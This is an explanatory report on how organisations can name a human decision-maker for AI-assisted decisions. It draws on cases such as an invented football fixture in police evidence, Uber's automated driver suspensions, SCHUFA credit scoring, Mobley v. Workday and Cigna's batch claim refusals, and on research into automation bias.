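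The department could ask OVIC to lift the blocking requirements early if it had strong evidence of other safeguards. In its reply, the department accepted that it had breached both duties and promised to make all reasonable efforts to comply, but called the case an isolated incident. But it knew little about how its staff used AI tools. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, and ten replied when the department asked them how they used such tools. Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records that Georgie Crozier, a member of the state parliament, questioned the Minister for Children about the order in October 2024. The two-year blocking period has now ended, but the notice set no end date for the direction to staff. It is unclear whether the department still blocks the tools.

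Today's models handle context far better than the ChatGPT of 2023 and are much less likely to praise the parents for the doll. OVIC expected that such advances might change the risks. But the lawyer caught the report partly because it had oddly elaborate language, American spellings and sentences that made no sense. A current model would leave fewer of these clues, so a reader would have to find any remaining mistake by comparing the draft with the facts. The manager's review failed to do this, even though the contradiction was visible within the report itself.

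### An invented football match

A police case from 2025 shows how an invented fact can get into official evidence. The decision concerned a group, but the error could as easily have appeared in one person's file. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. West Midlands Police wanted to keep the visiting supporters out and gave evidence to a safety advisory group, which brings together local bodies to advise on public events. In a report of 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

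Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated how the police had prepared their evidence. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) reports that one interviewee said the false match came from a search using Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors and a committee of MPs that the force had not used AI for the report. He later wrote to the MPs to apologise and correct his evidence. According to Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*, the force had blamed a Google search for an error that came from Copilot.

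The advisory group had not been told about the invented match when it first advised excluding the supporters on 16 October, as the police briefings had not mentioned it. The group's chair then asked for the written report so that the group could consider the question afresh. Cooke still thought that the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend.

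Cooke also listed seven other inaccuracies in the report, without attributing them to AI. For example, the report claimed that 5,000 officers had been deployed when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch police told the inspectors that the number was 1,200. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, meaning that the force favoured evidence that fitted its expectations of the supporters. AI may have contributed more than he indicated in his letter. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that MPs found in February 2026 that Copilot had led to further inaccurate evidence.

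An invented football match should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look up past matches. But the force had not put all of the report through its intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. Once the claim was in a police document, the advisory group had little reason to suspect that it came from a chatbot.

The chief constable, Guildford, faced the heaviest consequences, though he had neither run the search nor taken the formal decision. Birmingham City Council took that decision on the advisory group's advice, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She still held Guildford ultimately responsible for the force's failures and said he had lost her confidence (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026). He retired that month.

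In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said it was investigating him for possible gross misconduct because he may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. It was also investigating three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It alleged that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

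The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put robust checks on any intelligence prepared with AI. It also calls for new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The search is more than a year old, and one error can't show how often Copilot or any current tool invents facts. Still, checking the fixture would have exposed the mistake whichever tool produced it.

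### Weighing the time saved against the errors

The main benefit of summaries and drafts is saving time. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) provides one of the clearest measurements. Officials who decide asylum claims read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. In two eight-week trials in 2024, some of them also received an AI summary of the interview. Those officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than colleagues without summaries, which implies averages of about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without.

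Technical specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officials saw them. The Home Office found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions, but that finding covers only summaries that passed the check. The saving of 23 minutes per case also excludes the specialists' time. Without the specialists, officials would save about 38 hours over 100 cases but receive about nine faulty summaries. If someone spent 23 minutes checking each summary, the saving would disappear. In an asylum claim, a missing detail could contribute to sending someone back to persecution.

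Other findings from the trials are weaker. Officials recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the participating offices because they were available. Only 26 people answered the evaluation survey; 77% of them said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, and some officials said this reduced the time saved. Adding references would help officials check the points in a summary more quickly, but would not help them find omissions.

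None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, and the Home Office says the tool does not replace any part of the process. But people are poor judges of such influence. In the hiring experiment, for example, participants followed recommendations they had rated as poor. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, argues that the tool does more than organise the evidence because it creates new text for the official to consider.

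The 9% error rate is also out of date. The Home Office used ChatGPT-4, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, an account of the trials by the campaign group Open Rights Group. A current model would probably make fewer errors, but the Home Office would have to measure how many fewer it makes on asylum interviews. In a 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government said it had not yet put the summary tool into operational use.

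Social workers already use AI to transcribe meetings and draft the notes. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and argues that the tools could give social workers much more time with the people in their care, but could cause serious harm if nobody reviews the output properly. The research drew on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

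Almost all the social workers interviewed saw real benefits and accepted full responsibility for what the AI tools produced, but they had very different views of how reliable the tools were and what human oversight involved, according to an extract in Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency and not on the people receiving care. Interviews can't establish how often the tools make mistakes, but these cover recent products, and a better model would not by itself settle what staff should check.

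Unlike a summary of a file, a transcript can't be checked against its source unless the council keeps a recording of the conversation. The social worker who was there may notice that something is missing if she reads the notes soon afterwards, but a manager who reads them a month later can't. The person the notes describe may never see them. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* warns of a similar loss in healthcare, where it could further disadvantage people who are already marginalised.

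People's own notes can also be unreliable. When West Midlands Police spoke to Dutch commanders about the Amsterdam match, nobody recorded the meeting. The officer who attended wrote notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Witnesses later gave differing accounts, and Cooke's inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said. An AI transcript with a saved recording would have given the inspectors something to check.

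The argument for using these tools is strongest when the reader already knows the material. Some asylum officials used the summary to refresh their memory of a case, and a social worker can check draft notes against her memory of a meeting she attended that morning. Someone who first learns about a case from a summary has no such knowledge, so she needs to read the source as well and will save less time.

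## Finding which decisions are covered and where each one is made

An organisation can put a named person in charge of a decision only if it knows the decision exists. So it first maps each process that affects individuals, such as hiring, benefit claims or account security, and marks every point where a person's outcome can change. At each point, it asks who or what decides the outcome.

The easiest way to find these decisions is to follow one person through the process and note each point where they could be turned away, paid less, delayed or cut off. Listing the software also helps. In *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026*, the law firm Harris Beach Murtha advises large employers to record every tool that screens, ranks, recommends, schedules, scores or routes candidates, however simple, and to grade each one by its influence on the outcome.

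A list of tools will not reveal every decision. For example, a recruitment system might close any application that nobody has opened within 60 days. It may be left off the list because it doesn't score anyone, but applicants still lose their chance of a job. To find such cases, the organisation can ask at each point in a process what would happen if nobody did anything more. If a person would still be rejected or suspended, that can happen without anyone having decided it should.

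The example in this and later sections is an invented employer that advertises 10 posts and receives 1,000 applications. Software scores each application against the job description and ranks them all. A recruiter reads the top 100, and everyone else gets a rejection email. The employer's map might look like this.

| Step | How an applicant can lose out | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Online form | Cannot apply without a driving licence | A manager, who set the rule in advance |
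| Ranking | Comes below 100th place and gets a rejection email | The software |
| Reading | Gets no interview | The recruiter, who can see the ranking |
| Interview | Gets no offer | The hiring manager |

The recruiter and the hiring manager chose among the top 100 applicants. Nobody read the other 900 applications, so the ranking decided those cases, though this employer would probably name those two people if asked who chooses its staff. The recruiter did choose to stop at 100, but she was deciding how much to read and would have stopped there whoever was in 101st place.

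### Decisions, significant decisions and fixed rules

The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), interprets the word broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026. It does not appear to have published a final version, so the wording could still change.

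A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a visa, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine all have legal effects. For other decisions, the ICO suggests considering the impact on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services and reputation. It also suggests considering the impact on their behaviour and choices, such as when a game profiles children to keep them playing longer. Recommending a film would not normally be significant, but freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be, even if the bank later lifts the freeze.

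The same decision can affect one person far more seriously than another. The ICO advises organisations to apply safeguards to everyone subject to a decision unless they are confident that they can identify who is seriously affected and limit the safeguards to those people.

The draft also distinguishes evaluating a person from applying a rule that a human has already set. If a shop decides not to accept a certain type of payment card, the till that rejects the card makes no decision. A lettings platform does make a decision if its software uses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to assess how risky they are, and then refuses them a property.

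In the invented employer's process, the licence requirement is a fixed rule and the ranking is an evaluation. The cut-off depends on that evaluation even though a human chose to read 100 applications, because the software determines which 100 by judging how well each applicant fits the job. A rule of reading the first 100 applications to arrive would involve no such judgement.

Points systems are harder to classify because they apply a fixed rule but also evaluate the person. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool described earlier, scores defendants with a formula that people wrote in advance. The ICO's draft does not address such formulas directly, but it says that designing a system is not meaningful human involvement in the decisions that follow. This suggests that a formula's author cannot count as the person who decided each case. An organisation should mark a points system as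 an evaluation, and record who set each simple rule so that someone is accountable for it.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology define significant decisions by type. In employment, according to Barnfield and Ruehr's *Algorithmic Bosses and Digital Colleagues*, these are decisions that provide or deny someone a job or contract, or that determine their pay, assigned work, promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. This list is quicker to use than the UK ICO's test, because a manager can see at once that it covers allocating shifts. The ICO's test can catch effects that nobody thought to list, such as damage to a worker's standing from an automated trust rating. An organisation could start its map with California's list and then use the ICO's test to look for gaps.

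According to Barnfield and Ruehr, American rules of this kind generally apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. They warn that a tool sold as "assistive" can meet that test if nobody meaningfully reviews its output. The invented employer's ranking would probably be covered in both places, since it determines who can be hired and no person considered the 900.

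### When a credit score is itself the decision

In the invented example, one organisation runs the whole process, but it is harder to tell who is responsible when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse refused to act against SCHUFA, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU court.

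In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful in the EU unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

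The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain it on the company that has the information.

The judgment means that adding a person at the end of a process does not always make that person the decision-maker. A bank employee may sign every refusal, but if she almost never departs from the score, EU law may treat the score as the decision. An organisation mapping its decisions should therefore check how often the later step changes the earlier result. In the invented example, if the recruiter nearly always interviews the highest-ranked applicants in order, the ranking may be deciding the top 100 cases as well as the other 900. High agreement could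 also mean that the ranking is good, so the employer would need to look at how she reached her choices.

The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it did not need to, because it relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks behaved. It has not applied the ruling to hiring. British courts may take a judgment given after Brexit into account, but they do not have to follow it. Article 22 still affects credit checks in the EU. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated checks on customers before visiting their homes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

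### Uber's driver suspensions

Uber's €824,990,000 fine shows why a map of decisions needs to separate those that look alike. The Dutch data protection authority made its decision on 17 August 2026 and published it four days later. It fined Uber both for the automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about them. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on the drivers' behalf (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). CNIL, the French regulator, passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there.

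Uber temporarily suspended drivers when their customer ratings were too low or when its systems flagged possible fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in either kind of deactivation decision. Both kinds were significant because a driver with a blocked account could not earn through Uber.

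Uber disputes part of this. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports for Reuters that Uber said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports only that Uber said it "no longer" automates them, which would imply that it once did. Gore-Langton cites Reuters for Uber's response, so Sterling's version is probably more accurate.

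Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out other years and other reasons, including suspensions over suspected fraud. It may be relevant to the size of the fine, but it cannot show whether a person made the 126 decisions. The authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land calculates that Uber's fine was about 1.85%. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practices, and Uber's appeal is still pending.

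An earlier Dutch case dealt with drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for fraud. Uber said that software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist team then investigated. Two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

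Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no proof that this was much more than a symbolic act, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

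WageIndicator also writes in its summary that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts the rest of its account and matches the lower court's view. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) confirms that the appeal court rejected Uber's reliance on human review. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the decisions, and in October 2023 Uber faced a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply.

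On paper, Uber's process involved two people when a driver lost his account, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what they had done. A map entry that reads "specialist team reviews case" doesn't provide that evidence. For each such entry, the organisation should find out what the reviewers see, whether they can stop the outcome and whether they ever have. It should also list temporary suspension separately from permanent closure, because a driver loses income as soon as the suspension takes effect, and a review before permanent closure comes too late to count as human involvement in the suspension.

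### What to do about the 900 unread applications

The invented employer has found a point where software makes the decision. The ICO's recruitment research, described earlier, suggests that many real employers are in the same position. The invented employer has three main ways to respond.

The recruiter could read all 1,000 applications. A person would then judge every applicant, and the recruiter could spot strong candidates whom the software had ranked too low. But she would have ten times as much to read, most of it about people who would not have got one of the 10 posts anyway. Reading everything would also not remove the ranking's influence, because a recruiter who knows that an applicant came 940th may look for reasons to agree. She should therefore form a view before she sees the applicant's position.

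She could instead use the ranking only to decide what to read first. She would read just as much but find promising applicants sooner. This works only if applicants at the end of the list can still succeed when she reaches them. If she has filled every interview slot by the 150th application, the ranking has determined the outcome of the other 850, even if she reads them later. The employer could prevent this by holding back all invitations until she has finished, but it would then lose much of the benefit of finding good candidates early. Holding back only some of the slots would be a compromise, but applicants near the bottom would compete for fewer places.

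The employer's other option is to admit that software rejects the 900 and apply the legal safeguards, which in the UK include a human review for anyone who asks. If one in ten asked for a review, the recruiter would read 190 applications instead of 1,000. The employer would have to offer those reviews before it filled the posts, because a later review could not get anyone a job. An employer in the EU would also have to show that one of Article 22's exceptions applied.

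This is much better than telling the 900 that a recruiter considered them. But it does not satisfy a rule that a named person decides every case, because nobody would decide most applicants' cases. An employer with such a rule needs to read every application or receive fewer. It could, for example, close the advertisement after 300 applications, although that would favour people who hear about jobs early, and discrimination law would still apply.

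Reading a random sample of the 900 would not solve the problem either. A sample of 50 might reveal that the software was ranking good applicants too low, but the other 850 people would still have had no human involvement in their cases. The ICO says in its draft that spot checks are not enough because a person has to be involved in every decision.

### The same pattern in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit concerns real rankings of this kind. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools evaluated and ranked applicants and in some cases rejected them automatically, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that Judge Lin's May 2025 ruling on the collective age claim also found that a ranking could be a hiring recommendation. That preliminary ruling addressed whether the applicants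 could sue together and did not establish that the rankings were discriminatory.

Workday argues, much as SCHUFA did, that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA lost, but American discrimination law has no equivalent of Article 22. The questions before Judge Lin are whether the tools unlawfully disadvantaged certain groups and, if so, whether Workday is liable.

Judging by the invented employer's map, Workday and the plaintiffs could each be right about different applicants for the same job. If a recruiter read an application and turned it down, Workday can fairly say that a person chose. If she stopped reading before she reached it, the ranking determined the outcome, even though the employer had full control over where she stopped.

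The judge made further rulings in 2026. In June, she let applicants outside California pursue claims under the state's law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, she also let stand a claim that the software filtered people out using indirect signs such as gaps in employment, which could disadvantage people who have been ill or disabled. She dismissed, on procedural grounds, a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans.

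In another ruling that June, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That may make it harder for the plaintiffs to show what the rankings did. Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice that unintentionally harms older people. In July, she refused to let the company appeal before the case ends.

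These rulings have not settled who rejected the applicants. Even where the software scored someone, the answer depends on both the score and how far down the list each employer's recruiters read.

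## Naming the decision-maker

Once an organisation has mapped its decisions, it can name a person for each one. Every case needs one identifiable person. A job title isn't enough, because several people may hold it. A team isn't enough either, because each member can assume that a colleague read the file properly. The organisation should name the person before work on the case begins, rather than after someone complains.

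A name on a letter is little evidence that the named person made the decision, since Joseph Pintarich's letter from the tax office had one. A real decision-maker needs authority to depart from the AI's output, knowledge of the subject, access to the file and enough time to read it.

### What a real decision-maker needs

Many organisations formally give staff the authority to overrule software but make it awkward to use. If a recruiter can accept the software's ranking with one click but has to write a justification and find a manager to depart from it, she will soon learn to accept it. The extra step is sometimes justified. Allegheny County's child welfare staff need a supervisor's approval to close some cases, which is reasonable because missing an endangered child is worse than making an unnecessary visit. But the supervisor then makes the final decision on those closures, so the county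 should name the supervisor as the decision-maker.

Competence means knowing the subject rather than how to operate the software. Someone hiring electricians has to know which licences count. In the bail research described earlier, the few judges who improved on the algorithm seem to have used relevant facts that it lacked. Giving authority to someone who doesn't know the subject may therefore make decisions worse.

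Access to the file means access to the original material, not just the AI's summary. The decision-maker should also have some way to fill gaps, such as phoning the applicant. Uber's reviewers never did the equivalent for drivers accused of fraud.

Time is the easiest of these to check. If the invented employer gives its recruiter 15 hours to decide 1,000 applications, she has 54 seconds for each. She can't read a CV properly in that time, whatever her authority or training. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets push people towards routinely accepting AI output instead of scrutinising it. An employer can work out the hours it needs by timing a few careful readers without the software and multiplying their average time per case by the number of cases.

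If the recruiter doesn't have enough time for all the cases, telling them to be careful won't help. The employer has to find more people, accept fewer cases or admit that the software is deciding.

### Panels, delegation, absence and handover

Panels make it harder to say who decided. Where a panel only advises, its chair can hear the other members and then decide in her own name. Where the law or an organisation's rules require a joint decision, the record should show who the members were and how each voted, and one of them should be responsible for explaining the result. Adding people doesn't necessarily add scrutiny. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss problems that an automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

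When a manager delegates a decision, the delegate becomes the named decision-maker and needs everything the manager would have needed to make it. The manager still answers for choosing a suitable person. The delegation should be in writing, partly because people can be wrong about their own powers, as the tax officer in Pintarich was. Under this rule, a manager can't delegate a decision to software, because software can't be held accountable for the result.

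The organisation needs a named deputy to cover the decision-maker's holidays and illness. If neither person is available, the case should wait, and the organisation should check that its systems don't close or reject it in the meantime. If waiting would hurt someone, such as a driver whose account is already suspended, the organisation needs a second deputy or has to lift the suspension until somebody can review the case.

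Handover is simpler if the organisation separates finished cases from unfinished ones. A recruiter who takes over an unfinished case should read it afresh, because her predecessor's notes are one more summary that she hasn't checked. In a finished case, the predecessor's name stays on the record as the person who decided. The successor takes over the duty to explain the decision and correct it if it was wrong, but she may not be able to reconstruct the reasons if her predecessor didn't write them down.

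The person affected by a decision doesn't always need to know the name of whoever made it. Child protection workers and fraud investigators may face threats, and giving out a reference number instead of a name can protect them while still letting the organisation trace the decision to one person. The affected person still needs a way to get an explanation from someone who knows the case.

### The system owner has a different job

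Many rules that require a "responsible person" for AI concern the system owner, not the person who decides each case. For example, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) requires most Australian central government departments and agencies to designate someone accountable for each use of AI within the policy's scope. The current version took effect on 15 December 2025.

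The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* calls this person an accountable use case owner. The owner registers the use with an "accountable official", who answers for the policy across the agency. The owner also assesses the tool's impact, monitors and evaluates it, and renews the assessment when necessary. There are further duties for high-risk uses.

An agency may split the owner's role, for example between its business and technology sides, change the owner as the project develops, and let other suitable staff carry out the work. Splitting the role makes sense for a tool, because the person who understands the software may know little about the service it supports, but it would work badly for an individual decision, because each owner could say that the other had checked it.

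The standard lists 13 minimum fields for an agency's register. They include the owner's name and email address, the type of AI and two risk ratings, but none records who decides the cases the tool is used in. An agency could complete every field and still be unable to tell a benefit claimant who had refused her claim. It could fix this by adding a field that points to the named decision-makers or to the team rota that lists them.

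The EU's AI Act deals more closely with individual cases. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires the system's design to let these people disregard or override its output. Neither article specifies whether the overseer decides each case. An employer could assign oversight of its ranking software to one analyst who watches for faults while recruiters decide on the applicants, or it could give both jobs to the recruiters. The high-risk duties are not due to apply until December 2027, so employers have time to choose between these arrangements.

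AI agents, which carry out tasks and use other software with little supervision, make the distinction more important. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence about them. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO suggested organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose, permissions and capabilities. Nothing in the call document is binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the responses will feed into a statutory code. The call has now closed, and the ICO expects to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to its executive director (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*).

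Suppose one agent collects applications, a second checks qualifications against a database and a third drafts rejections for a recruiter to approve. If the second agent looks up the wrong person, the recruiter sees only a letter that mentions a missing qualification. Each agent may have a registered owner who did their job, even though nobody considered the applicant. The ICO's document treats this problem separately from ownership. Legal 500 explains that organisations have to look at the whole workflow, and that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions may not be meaningful. The ICO recommends that the reviewer have authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations.

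One person can be both system owner and decision-maker, especially in a small firm, but this creates a conflict of interest. Someone who chose the software and defended its cost has a reason to believe its scores. If an employer can't separate the roles, it can at least have someone else look at complaints about the tool.

### Laws that reserve a decision for a person

Some laws go beyond oversight and require a human to make the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. The article would apply to both the temporary and the permanent suspensions in Uber's case. It also removes the exceptions that the GDPR allows, so a platform can't avoid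 the ban on automated decisions by relying on a contract or the worker's consent.

The directive also requires platforms to give workers written reasons for such decisions and a contact person to discuss the facts with. The contact person must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't have to be the person who decided. A platform could therefore comply even if the person a courier speaks to hadn't seen his file before he called. Making the decision-maker the contact, at least at first, would avoid this, though a courier in an angry dispute may prefer to speak to someone new.

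Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and several were late. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had not published a draft by 28 September, although the chamber representing its states had just asked the federal government for one. According to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, Hungary had taken no steps. Workers generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has passed its own law, so many drivers still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR.

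California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers a narrower decision, whether treatment is medically necessary, and is more exact about who may make it. Software used by health insurers may not deny, delay or change care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

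The law allows insurers to use AI in these reviews, and its ban covers only decisions that go against the patient. An insurer may let software approve treatment, which is quick and carries less risk for the patient, though it can still waste money. Employers could apply the same rule where a favourable decision harms nobody else. Hiring is different because when 1,000 people apply for ten posts, each approval leaves one fewer post for the other applicants.

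SB 1120 covers the reviewer's competence and the evidence she has to consider, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the review. An insurer could employ a qualified doctor, give her the full record and expect her to finish in seconds.

### 300,000 refusals and one ruling

In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) alleged that something like this had already happened at Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers. They described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors signed off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

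According to internal records that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. Each refusal had the name of a doctor behind it who was licensed and presumably competent but, if the reporting is right, had not looked at the case.

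Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment for common and fairly cheap tests, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Doctors still need to read the refusals, whether or not the software that sorted them counts as AI. Cigna's point about timing is stronger, because a refused payment is less dangerous than a refused operation. But a refused payment can leave the patient with the bill, and a patient who fears another bill may skip the next test.

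Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors spent or whether Cigna broke the law.

In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall decided which documents the UK's tax authority, HMRC, should hand over in 11 linked appeals worth about £15 million. He disclosed that he had used AI, and the decision appears to be the first of its kind published in the UK, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*.

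McNall used the AI mainly to summarise the documents. Under the official judicial guidance he described, judges have a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material," he wrote. He said the case suited this approach because the parties had put everything in writing and he didn't have to judge whether any witness was honest.

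The ruling shows signs that someone weighed the case. McNall noticed that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, and concluded that HMRC's search may have been inadequate. He ordered a further search, narrowed two of the taxpayers' requests and refused a fifth category of documents, which included exchanges with foreign tax authorities. Detailed reasons are weaker evidence of human thought than they used to be, since a current model could write them. The parties have to take McNall's word for how he checked the summaries, but they know what to ask about and could seek permission to appeal.

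McNall had everything a person needs to own a decision. He had the legal power to decide either way, expertise in tax law and the parties' submissions in front of him, and nothing in the ruling suggests that he was short of time. As a judge, he was also independent, so no manager could discipline him for disagreeing with Copilot. A claims reviewer with a daily target has much less protection, so a similar statement at the bottom of her letters would mean less.

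### Whether accountability makes people check

One reason to name a decision-maker is the hope that she will be more careful. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who studied automation in simulated cockpits, ran the best-known tests of this. Their student volunteers used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid prompted them when something needed a response. The volunteers knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

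In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students did this task under conditions that differed only in whether they had the aid. The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 against 83.68). An employer that measures only overall accuracy could therefore overlook that the aid made people worse at noticing its mistakes.

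In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task to test whether accountability would reduce these errors. They told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what the students had to justify. Those who answered for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, both in missing events and in following bad advice. Making students answer for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, didn't have the same benefit. This last result is probably the most useful for employers, because a recruiter whose manager asks only whether she has cleared the week's applications is accountable for speed, even if her job description calls for sound decisions.

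The effect is less certain among professionals. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that, in studies of two groups, people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots, telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. The pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

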